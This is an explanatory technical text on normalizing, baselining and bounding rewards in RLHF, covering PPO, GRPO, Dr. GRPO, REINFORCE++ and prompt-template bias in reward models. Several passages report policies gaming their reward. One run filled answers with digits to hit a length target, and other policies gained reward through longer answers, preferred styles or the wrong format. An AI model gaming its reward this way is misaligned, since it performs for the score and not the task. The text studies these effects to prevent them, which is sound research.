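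Plain REINFORCE still did better than the worked example would suggest. One likely reason is that Spangher and colleagues kept the best settings for each algorithm, and the best learning rate for REINFORCE, with or without a baseline, was the lowest they tried. Small steps let more samples average out before the policy has changed much. The damage also depends on how far the raw scores lie from zero, which the experiment did not vary. A missing baseline would be fairly harmless if the reward model's scores were near zero, but not if they averaged −8.5. The results therefore support using a baseline but give little indication of how badly raw scores can fail.

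### Whether PPO's value model is enough

A PPO pipeline would avoid this problem if its value model learned every query's average score perfectly. The model's prediction would then include the offset C(x), and subtracting the prediction would remove it.

However, the value model has to learn those offsets during the run. Lambert's example code includes an optional clip that stops the training loss from rewarding a change of more than 0.2 in any prediction per batch. With this clip, a value model whose predictions start near 0 needs about 43 batches to reach an average score of −8.5, which is a tenth of a 420-update run. Until then, most advantages are strongly negative. Starting the value model from a copy of the reward model may not help much, because Nikulkov found that a reward model's outputs partway through an answer can be several points away from its final score.

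An error in the value model can also distort the length of answers. PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which combines the observed reward with the value model's predictions at later tokens, in a mixture set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If every prediction is too low by the same amount e, the error cancels between neighbouring tokens but not at the last one, where the score arrives. The advantage of a token k places before the last one is then too high by λ^k × e. At λ = 0.95, the last token gets the full error and a token 50 places earlier gets 8% of it.

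The last token of a finished answer is the end token, so value predictions that are too low encourage the policy to stop, and predictions that are too high discourage it. In Ahmadian et al.'s dialogue runs with Llama, where rewards were positive, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE with a running average. A value model that lagged behind the scores could have caused the difference, but Ahmadian et al. did not test this.

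Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested whether PPO benefits from a second baseline. Before training, they generated up to five answers to each query with the supervised model and scored them. During PPO, they kept the value model and subtracted each query's average score from its new rewards. With a perfect value model, the subtraction would change nothing, because the value predictions would fall by the same amount as the rewards.

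The new method seemed to improve on ordinary PPO. GPT-4 compared answers from the two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. The new method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness, 28 on summaries and 6.1 on a separate safety dataset. Scores from an independent reward model showed smaller gains in dialogue. The new method's answers scored higher 54.4% of the time on hh-rlhf and 51.8% on the safety dataset, compared with 74.0% on summaries.

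On helpfulness, the lead over PPO grew with the number of reference answers, from 2.9 points with one to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. A single answer may be unusually good or bad, and its score then shifts every advantage for that query. However, the evaluation used only 100 queries per task, and the paper elsewhere gives the lead with five answers as 23 points.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting the reference scores made the rewards much smaller, so they multiplied the result by the ratio of the raw scores' running average to that of the new scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger or better-scaled updates. The experiment is reasonable evidence that PPO can still be improved when it has a value model, but it doesn't establish that query offsets caused the gain.

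The rescaling can also fail when the reward model's zero point is arbitrary, because the multiplier is the average raw score divided by the policy's average lead over the reference answers. If raw scores average 6.25 and the lead is 0.25, the multiplier is 25. If raw scores average −8.5 and the lead is 0.5, the multiplier is −17, and training rewards the worse answers. A small pipeline that copies the method should subtract the reference scores and leave out this multiplier.

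## Normalizing and bounding the reward, and what each method costs

Subtracting a baseline removes the arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores but leaves their scale arbitrary. A gap of 3 between two answers may reflect a real difference in quality, or it may only result from consistent labellers and a long training run. Most pipelines therefore divide the scores by a measure of their spread, and some also cap them so that one extreme score can't dominate an update.

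The table lists the usual formulas, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in a batch, and m_x and s_x are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for one query's answers. s_run is the standard deviation of the scores so far in training, and s_A is the batch-wide standard deviation after subtracting each query's mean. z is any normalized score, and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same query.

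| Method | Formula | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch whitening | (r − m) / s | Gives every batch a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 | Leaves differences between query offsets |
| Running-deviation scaling | r / s_run | Keeps the unit steady during training | Shrinks the reward if s_run keeps growing |
| GRPO's normalization | (r − m_x) / s_x | Removes each query's offset and unit | Magnifies trivial gaps |
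| REINFORCE++ with a baseline | (r − m_x) / s_A | Removes offsets but keeps large gaps larger than small ones | One extreme score weakens every other update |
| Clipping | clip(z, −δ, δ) | Limits outliers | Gives answers beyond the limit the same reward |
| Sigmoid shaping | σ(r − r_ref) | Keeps the reward between 0 and 1 | Gives almost no signal far from the reference score |
| Tanh shaping | tanh((r − m_x) / s_x) | Keeps the reward between −1 and 1 | Inherits the gaps that GRPO magnifies |

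### Whitening a batch

Whitening applies the same shift and scale to every query's scores, so it doesn't remove the differences between the queries' offsets. In the earlier example of a mixed batch, one query's answers scored 6.0 and 6.5, and another's scored −4.0 and −3.5. Whitening turns these scores into 0.95, 1.05, −1.05 and −0.95. The gaps that matter, between answers to the same query, shrink from 0.5 to 0.1, and the offsets still dominate the update.

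The code from Ziegler and colleagues, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduces, has an option that subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds the original mean back. The last step is likely there because PPO can give each token its own reward, with the KL penalty spread over all the tokens and the reward model's score added to the last one. Suppose a 50-token answer scores 6 and the KL penalty is negligible. The mean reward per token is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.84, so full whitening, which doesn't add the mean back, subtracts 0.14 from every token's reward and penalizes longer answers. If the score were −6, each extra token would add 0.14 instead. The reward model's arbitrary zero point would then influence whether answers became shorter or longer. Adding the mean back reduces the effect to about 0.02 per token but does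 not remove it.

### Dividing by a running deviation

Running-deviation scaling comes from older work on reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated robots. The paper suggests that scaling helps by bringing rewards to about the same size as the predictions of a newly initialized value model.

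The evidence from RLHF is less favourable to scaling. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO training of 7-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern with and without it. This fits the earlier explanation, because the value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it already had roughly the right scale. Shen and colleagues, who proposed subtracting the scores of reference answers, found that scaling significantly slowed learning in Llama-7B. The running deviation kept growing during training, so the scaled rewards kept shrinking.

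The KL penalty may explain part of the disagreement. Dividing the reward by s_run but leaving the penalty alone has the same effect as multiplying β by s_run. If s_run grows from 1 to 3, the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model triples. Zheng and colleagues seem to have run their comparison without a KL penalty, in which case this could not have affected their result. Neither group found a benefit. A team that wants a steadier reward scale can compute one divisor before training and keep it fixed.

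### How GRPO magnifies noise

GRPO computes the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − m_x) / (s_x + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next table applies the formula to two queries with four answers each.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 6.49, 6.50, 6.50, 6.51 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 3.5, 6.5, 6.5, 9.5 | 2.12 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

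Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would prefer the top answer to the bottom one 50.5% of the time for the first query and 99.8% of the time for the second, but GRPO gives both preferences the same weight.

Rounding alone can create such a gap. Many pipelines run the reward model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values near 6.5 are about 0.03 apart. Two answers whose exact scores differ by 0.001 can therefore round to scores 0.03 apart, and GRPO then treats one as clearly better. The steps are twice as large near −8.5, so a large offset makes the problem worse.

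In a group of G answers, no normalized score can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers and 2.65 for eight. GRPO's advantages therefore can't explode as the standard deviation approaches zero, although *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that they do. The factor that multiplies each score gap does grow without limit. It is about 141 for the first query in the table and 0.47 for the second, a ratio of 300.

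Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate. An unusual score increases the group standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so outstanding answers get too little credit. By their formula, in a group of four, this divisor is about twice as large for an answer three standard deviations above the true average as for an average answer.

A larger ε is an easy partial remedy. With ε = 0.1, the largest advantage falls to 0.09 for the first query and only to 1.35 for the second. The right ε depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a team has to look at its own scores before choosing one.

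Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With graded rewards, GRPO's division makes a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 look much like one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares the two approaches on open-ended tasks with graded rewards. Replacing the division with a fixed multiplier of 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. This is direct evidence against the division for graded scores, though a higher training reward does not prove that the answers were better.

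### The Dr. GRPO critique

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already objected to dividing rewards by their standard deviation in a different setting. They trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of the answers to a question are correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is small for very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight.

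*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of that function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a small gain on a very hard question counts about five times as much as the same gain on a medium one.

The effect is mild in small groups. With eight answers, a group gets the most weight when exactly one answer is right or exactly one is wrong, and that is only 1.5 times the weight of an evenly split group. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that when questions classed as unlearnable produced an update in a real run, their average weight was about 17% higher than that of easy questions. But they produced one on only 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy questions, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

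Reward model scores have no such limit, as the ratio of 300 above shows, so the objection to the division is stronger for RLHF than for the maths problems that prompted it.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens both have an advantage of −1, the division gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one. Because the penalty per token is smaller in longer answers, the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the widely used libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl.

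Dr. GRPO drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO kept producing longer answers even after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO's answers stopped growing and its wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning accuracy. Because the experiment removed both divisions together and the improvement was mainly in length, the result is stronger evidence about dividing by length than about dividing by the standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists other methods that skip the standard deviation, such as GPG and AAPO, which rely on data filtering, clipping or momentum for stability.

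### A preference between equal options

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a two-armed bandit whose arms had the same average reward, so there was nothing to learn. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever arm the policy already favoured.

If both arms draw their payoffs from the same distribution, dividing by the standard deviation can't cause this drift alone, because each arm's normalized payoffs still average zero. GRPO's clip is a more likely cause. Suppose the policy picks arm A 90% of the time and arm B 10% of the time, and the clipping range is 0.2, which sets the upper limit at a 20% relative increase. A's probability can rise by at most 11% before it reaches 1, so it never reaches the limit. B's probability reaches the limit when it rises from 10% to 12%. Above 12%, good payoffs no longer raise B's probability, but bad ones still lower it.

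Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make GRPO favor one arm over another when both have the same average reward but different risks. Suppose A always gives a reward of 1, and B gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. In a group with one sample of each, A has the higher reward 90% of the time. GRPO assigns +1 to the sample with the higher reward and −1 to the other, so A's average advantage is 0.8. Without the division, A's average advantage is 0, because B's rare large advantage balances its frequent small disadvantages.

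Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards. RLOO left its accuracy unchanged, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. A team that ran only one seed could easily have mistaken either change for a real effect.

### Normalizing across the whole batch

REINFORCE++ does not divide by each query's standard deviation. Its plain version samples one answer per query and whitens the advantages across the batch, so differences between query offsets remain. Its version with a baseline subtracts each query's group mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. For the two queries in the GRPO example, the batch standard deviation is 1.5, so the largest advantages become 0.007 and 2, which preserves the 300-fold difference between the score gaps.

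Hu and colleagues tested the methods on general chat by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 queries. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain version scored 46.7 with one answer per query, about the same as GRPO's 46.8 with four. RLOO scored 44.6 with four. The result gives little support to the idea that GRPO's division is harmful in RLHF, since RLOO has no such division and scored lower. GRPO's policy also moved away from the reference model faster than the plain version's, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking, though its final score was just as good.

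The version with a baseline averaged 24.1% across five maths benchmarks that required a 7-billion-parameter model to use Python, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. About 70% of its lead over GRPO came from a single benchmark, and the two methods also estimated the KL divergence differently, so the improvement may not be due to normalization. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger study by another group, which found batch-wide normalization only slightly better than per-query normalization.

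Batch-wide normalization gives less protection against outliers than GRPO does, although Hu and colleagues call it robust to them. Suppose a batch has 256 queries with four answers each, and rewards have a standard deviation of about 1 within each group. If the reward model scores one faulty answer 100 points above the other three answers to its query, the batch standard deviation rises to about 2.9. Advantages for the other queries shrink to about a third of their size, and the faulty answer gets an advantage of 26. GRPO would have limited it to 1.73, so clipping matters more with batch-wide normalization.

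In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used the version with a baseline for Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, they scored the initial model's answers and used the mean and standard deviation of those scores to standardize all later rewards. Standardizing doesn't affect the advantages, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant and dividing by the batch standard deviation cancels any common factor. It does make the logged rewards of different reward models comparable, which helps in spotting reward hacking.

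### When the scores have too little spread

Dividing by a small deviation magnifies noise, but leaving the scores undivided can bring learning almost to a halt. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(x) STD(x)^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward for query x, STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers, and L is the answer length in tokens. γ(x) measures how strongly the policy's weights can affect its token scores. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100, even if all the policy's answers are very poor.

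In PPO too, queries with little reward spread contribute little to the update compared with the others. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the update for the whole batch rather than for each query.

The team found many such queries in three of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Often the pretrained model continued the text instead of doing the task, so all its answers got similarly low rewards. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the initial spread of a query's rewards had a correlation of 0.48 with how much its average reward changed during reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 during supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not fix the problem, but a little supervised training beforehand did. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach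 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

GRPO's division counteracts the shrinking gradient, but it can't help when all the answers have exactly the same score. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that length. The model soon filled its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. Every answer then had the same length, so every advantage was 0 and learning stopped less than 1% of the way through the dataset.

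The numbers were probably a shortcut, because Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token. A 256-token answer has 256 characters if it is all digits and about a thousand if it is in English. Among answers that reach the token limit, those made of digits therefore come closest to 20 characters. Once all eight answers in a group took this form, only the KL penalty still affected the policy. It brought the measured divergence down to about 0.05, but the reward never recovered.

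The spread also depends on the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum training time about ten times longer. Even an accurate reward model can produce a low variance, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks answers, not on how far apart it scores them.

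To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat version of that reward by compressing the gaps between scores while keeping the ranking. Its variance on the initial policy's answers was 0.11. Five ordinary reward models, scaled to be comparable, had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of those answers correctly. Training on the flat reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

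Across the five ordinary models and the flat one, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. This is a small sample, and one of the six models was artificial. The advantage of high variance also depends on stopping early. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall because of reward hacking. In a second experiment, a public 2-billion-parameter reward model had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers.

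The five ordinary models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. Training on only such pairs, rather than none, doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 59% to 66%. This fits the earlier argument that close pairs stretch the reward scale, though here the stretching was useful. A small team can check the variance before training by scoring about ten answers per query.

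### Clipping and bounded rewards

Zheng and colleagues replaced each reward with

clip( (r − m) / s, −δ, δ )

so that no reward could be more than δ from zero. Runs with a larger δ reached higher rewards, but people did not necessarily prefer the resulting answers. A δ of 0.3 kept training stable for a while, although the warning signs of collapse, such as longer answers and greater KL divergence, still grew steadily. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on low entropy gave lasting stability. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose clip together with such a penalty, and their final recipe, PPO-max, ran for 10,000 steps.

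A tight clip discards most of the information in the scores. If they follow a standard normal distribution, clipping at δ = 0.3 gives 76% of answers one of the two extreme rewards. Query offsets make this worse. In the whitening example, the first query's answers scored 0.95 and 1.05, and a clip at 0.3 would set both to 0.3. Subtracting each query's mean before clipping avoids this.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues for limiting the reward smoothly with a sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), because very high rewards can stop tracking quality and make the value model unstable. Here r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. Subtracting r_ref cancels any offset shared by answers to the same query, and the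 value model only has to predict a number between 0 and 1.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports the concern about high scores. After 5 million new queries failed to improve the policy, the paper found that reward hacking became more frequent and more severe as scores rose. Its remedy was to train first on low-scoring queries.

A sigmoid rewards improvement less as scores rise above the reference. Moving from 1 to 2 points above it raises the reward by 0.15, while moving from 6 to 7 raises it by only 0.0016. This helps if scores that high are mostly errors, but it hurts if the reference answer was poor. If GRPO's normalization comes after the sigmoid, it can stretch the 0.0016 gap back to full size.

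Shaping can also shift the average advantage away from zero, which brings back the problem a baseline was meant to solve. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) normalizes rewards within each query and then shrinks them asymmetrically, citing concerns about the effects of negative updates, and reports steadier training. But halving only the negative advantages in the GRPO example would leave an average of +0.18, so the policy would become slightly more likely to repeat whatever it had written. Subtracting the mean again would prevent this but would undo part of the intended asymmetry.

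### Bounded rewards in Nemotron-Cascade

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards in *Nemotron-Cascade* as one of several measures to stabilize RLHF. They normalized the scores within each group, as GRPO does, then applied tanh to keep them between −1 and 1. They also used a small KL penalty and a sequence-level loss, which averages over the tokens in each answer and then over answers. A token-level loss instead averages over all the tokens in the batch at once.

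The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before any collapse. Style control adjusts the Arena-Hard score for features such as length, and AIME 2025 is a maths competition.

| Reward model | Measures | Step | Arena-Hard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
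| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, bounded reward | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, bounded reward | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B | No KL penalty, token-level loss | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the sequence-level loss added 200 stable steps and the bounded reward another 400. But the bounded reward raised only the plain Arena-Hard score, while the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 points and the maths score by 2. Much of the extra training therefore probably went into style. Wang and colleagues observed that policies trained with this reward model tended to gain reward by writing longer answers. Bounding the reward limits how much a single answer can gain from its length, but the policy can still get that gain on every query.

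With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and the scores were slightly higher. The two sets of runs used different policies, so their absolute scores can't be compared. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one policy with reward models of several sizes. Training with the largest gave the best style-controlled score and an AIME 2025 score about 3 points higher than training with the smallest. They conclude that smaller reward models give noisier scores, and that teams should use the stabilising measures only when training shows signs of instability.

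Tanh does not correct the noise that GRPO magnifies. In the earlier example, it turns ±1.41 into ±0.89 for both queries, although the original gap was 0.02 for one and 6 for the other. Tanh mainly limits outliers within a group, which GRPO's normalization has already limited to some extent.

The sequence-level loss uses the division by length that Liu and colleagues blame for longer answers, yet here it helped to keep answers short. The difference may depend on which answers have positive advantages. Dividing by length weakens the push against long answers when they tend to be wrong, as they can be in maths, and the push towards them when a reward model favours them.

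The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so most teams with small pipelines will use a reward model closer in size to the 7-billion-parameter one. They may well need the stabilising measures, but they should check answer length and style-controlled scores before treating extra stable training steps as progress.

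## How formatting in the query becomes a shortcut

If a reward model gives extra points for a certain layout, the policy will drift towards that layout even if the team normalizes and clips the scores, because these steps change the size of a reward but not what earns it. The extra points can come from labellers who like the layout, or from the query offset, C(x), which leaves the best policy unchanged only if it depends on the query alone.

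### How a policy can earn an offset

A policy does not choose its queries. If a reward model adds 10 points to every answer to the goldfish query, the policy gets those points whatever it writes, so the bonus does not favor one answer over another.

But a reward model reads the query and the answer as one sequence, so it can infer the offset from either. Suppose every request for a poem in the training set comes with two poems, and every request for an article comes with two articles. No pair contains both a poem and an article, so the loss doesn't constrain the difference between their scores. The reward model might add 1 point for articles and subtract 2 for poems. It would rank the training pairs equally well whether it inferred this offset from the words "write a poem" in the query or from the line breaks in the answer.

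Whether the reward offset comes from the query or from the layout of the answer matters once the policy starts generating answers. When asked for a poem about goldfish, the policy occasionally writes a short article about them instead. If the offset comes from the query, the poem and the article both lose 2 points. If it comes from the layout, the article scores 3 points more than an equally good poem. At β = 0.05, that 3-point advantage cancels the KL penalty on a log-probability ratio of 60.

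A per-query baseline does not help, because it removes only what all answers to the query share. In a group with three poems at −2 and one article at 1, the average is −1.25 and the article's advantage is 2.25. GRPO divides this by the group's standard deviation, which gives 1.73, the maximum for a group of four answers.

The training pairs also don't train the reward model to penalize the article. Both texts in every pair have the requested format, so any reward for following the request cancels out of the loss, as does anything else they share. A later section examines a policy that always answered "A" or "B", which this fault would produce if multiple-choice queries had the highest offset.

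### Prompt-template bias

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave this fault its name. They write the reward model's score as

r(x, y) = r′(x, y) + C(x, ȳ)

where r′ is the score without the bias and ȳ is the average answer to the query, which stands for whatever the collected answers have in common, such as the layout of an academic paper. If the answers share nothing, the bias reduces to the ordinary query offset. They argue that preference data are too scarce, and the answers to each query too alike, for that to happen often.

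Their argument turns on answers in the wrong format. Suppose query x_b asks for a brief on some topic. Let y_b be a brief and y_ab an academic paper on the same topic. The reward model prefers the paper if

r′(x_b, y_ab) + C(x_b, ȳ_a) > r′(x_b, y_b) + C(x_b, ȳ_b)

where ȳ_a and ȳ_b are a typical paper and a typical brief. Wang and colleagues take the two r′ terms to be about equal, since both texts cover the topic, and the larger offset then decides. A careful human would give the paper a lower score for ignoring the request. But a reward model can't learn that from pairs that always respect the format, so the assumption is plausible for such data.

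To look for the bias, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 query-answer pairs in 20 formats, with every query asking for a particular format, and trained a reward model from Llama-2-7B. On held-out data, the model gave tech articles far higher scores on average than other formats. A harmless offset that depends only on the query would produce the same pattern, because each tech article answered a query that asked for one. For a more telling test, the team had GPT-4 answer held-out queries in several formats, including ones the queries hadn't asked for, and compared the scores.

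One query asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating in plain language. The table shows the scores from an ordinary reward model and from two corrected ones.

| Format of the answer | Ordinary | Template correction | Template and length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech article | −3.01 | −5.76 | 2.51 |
| Advertisement | −3.15 | −4.19 | 4.48 |
| Personal reflection | −7.50 | −6.83 | 0.50 |
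| Dated record | −7.88 | −6.52 | −0.61 |
| Poem | −8.50 | −5.92 | 2.28 |

The ordinary reward model put the tech article first, but only 0.14 points ahead of the advertisement, which amounts to a 53% chance that a labeller would prefer it. The advertisement beat the other three formats by more than 4 points. The tech article could also easily pass for an advertisement, since it welcomes the reader to a revolution in dietary management and praises a product called the Smart Health Plate. In another of the team's examples, the query asked for a journal entry about the night sky, and the ordinary model ranked the tech article fifth. The examples show that a reward model can prefer the wrong format, but not that it gives tech articles a fixed bonus across queries.

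*Poolwise* (2026) provides broader evidence that part of the offset comes from the answer. It splits 356 queries from the HelpSteer2 validation set at their median length. People rated the answers to the longer and shorter queries about equally helpful, but for 10 of 17 reward models, the difference in scores between the two halves was clearly larger than the difference in human ratings. Substantial differences remained when the models scored the same answers under a single generic query, so those differences must come from the answers. They could involve length or subject matter as well as layout, but a policy can increase its reward through any of these.

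### A correction that never reads the answer

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second linear head to the reward model. The head sits at the last token of the query and outputs an estimate of the bias, C. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

η [ ( r(x, y⁺) − C )² + ( r(x, y⁻) − C )² ]

with η = 0.05. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is r − C.

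Subtracting C can't remove the bias by itself. The head produces C before the answer begins, so C is the same for every answer to the query. Like a learned baseline, C never changes which of two answers to that query scores higher.

Any change in ranking must therefore come from the penalty's effect on the reward model's training. For a single pair, the penalty is smallest when C equals the average of the two scores, which leaves a penalty of ηΔr²/2, where Δr is the gap between them. This limits the gap: for a pair that the model can rank with certainty, the best gap is about 2.1 points, whereas the plain loss has no finite optimum. But if a query reveals which format its answers will have, C can match each format's average score exactly, and a bonus for tech articles adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore does not directly target the fault. Wang and colleagues concede that they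 have not proved that the corrected model ranks mismatched answers properly. For the healthy-eating query, the correction put the advertisement first by 1.57 points. For the journal entry, it moved the tech article up from fifth to third.

The team also trained Llama-2-7B policies with PPO, using reward models trained on about 76,000 rows of ordinary dialogue. In the table below, DROP tests reading comprehension, BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. The last two columns give the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark.

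| Reward model | DROP | BBH | MT-Bench | Chat accuracy | Hard chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5 | 31.7 | 3.09 | 89.7 | 41.9 |
| Template correction | 31.6 | 31.0 | 2.98 | 74.0 | 34.4 |
| Template and length correction | 31.6 | 32.0 | 3.67 | 88.2 | 45.4 |

On its own, the template correction raised the DROP score by 2 points but lowered the reward model's accuracy on chat by nearly 16 points. Adding a length correction, which is meant to keep the quality score from tracking the number of tokens, recovered most of the loss and gave the best conversation score. This comparison is between weak models, since all three reward models ranked fewer than half of the hard chat pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

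Wang and colleagues studied the problem because they had noticed models in industrial products settling on one format, but they do not report how often a trained policy ignored the requested format, with or without the correction. A few hundred queries that each name a format, and a classifier to label the answers, would be enough to measure this.

Based on the algebra, a more direct remedy would be to include pairs that compare formats. For a poem request, the preferred text would be a poem and the rejected text an equally good article. For an article request, the roles would be reversed. The format offset would then no longer cancel, and a fixed bonus for either format would misrank half the pairs.

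*RMGAP* (2026) uses this design as a test. Each item has four answers in different styles and a separate query for each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one query asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one. Because the right answer changes with the query, a reward model can't succeed by favouring one style. Two recent 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork series scored 68% and 70%, and an older one scored 65%. Even good reward models that are small enough for a small pipeline to run often miss the style a query asks for.

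### Why a few templates make cues reliable

Small query sets often come from a handful of templates, each a fixed sentence with a slot for the topic. If 5,000 pairs come from five templates, the dataset may cover a thousand topics per template but only five requested formats. A reward model trained on this dataset has closer to five independent examples than 5,000 of how scores should depend on format.

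Scarce data also make irrelevant cues look dependable. If a cue is unrelated to quality and appears in only one text of each of k pairs, the probability that it is always in the preferred text or always in the rejected one is 2^(1−k). For k = 5 that is 1 in 16, so among 100 irrelevant cues that each appear in five pairs, about six will predict the label perfectly. For k = 20 it is about 1 in 500,000. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same model wrote all the preferred texts for one template and tends to open with a heading, even a thousand pairs amount to only one independent observation of the link between headings and preference.

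The bonus for a perfectly reliable cue keeps growing during training, but a large, varied dataset usually contains counterexamples that stop this.

Benchmarks can have the same flaw as training sets. In every maths pair in RewardBench, the correct answer puts its final result in a LaTeX box and the wrong answer puts its result under a markdown heading. *reWordBench* swapped the two layouts without changing the maths, and one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model was evidently relying partly on the box. Its accuracy was still well above chance after the swap, so it was also responding to the content. A small team that tested its reward model only on the original pairs would not have detected the reliance on formatting.

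### Changing the format but not the meaning

*reWordBench* also applies this idea more widely, making 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's pairs that should not alter which answer is better. Some wrap the texts in quotation marks, put spaces around punctuation or introduce typing errors. Others change only the query, for example by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, or by pasting in the preferred answer with an instruction to ignore it.

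The team trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 in the standard way. Averaged over the changes, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Most of the changes alter the answers too, so these averages don't isolate the effect of the query. Of seven public reward models that output a score directly, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) focuses on the query and reports that small changes to its opening words can shift a reward model's preferences.

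To reduce this problem, *reWordBench* has another model paraphrase each training answer and penalises the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. This cut the loss of accuracy on chat from 15.3 to 7.9 points and helped with changes that look nothing like a paraphrase, but it lowered accuracy on the unchanged chat pairs from 93.6% to 90.5%. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers, a judge preferred the picks of the model trained this way in up to 59% of cases. In early trials, paraphrasing the queries worked less well than paraphrasing the answers.

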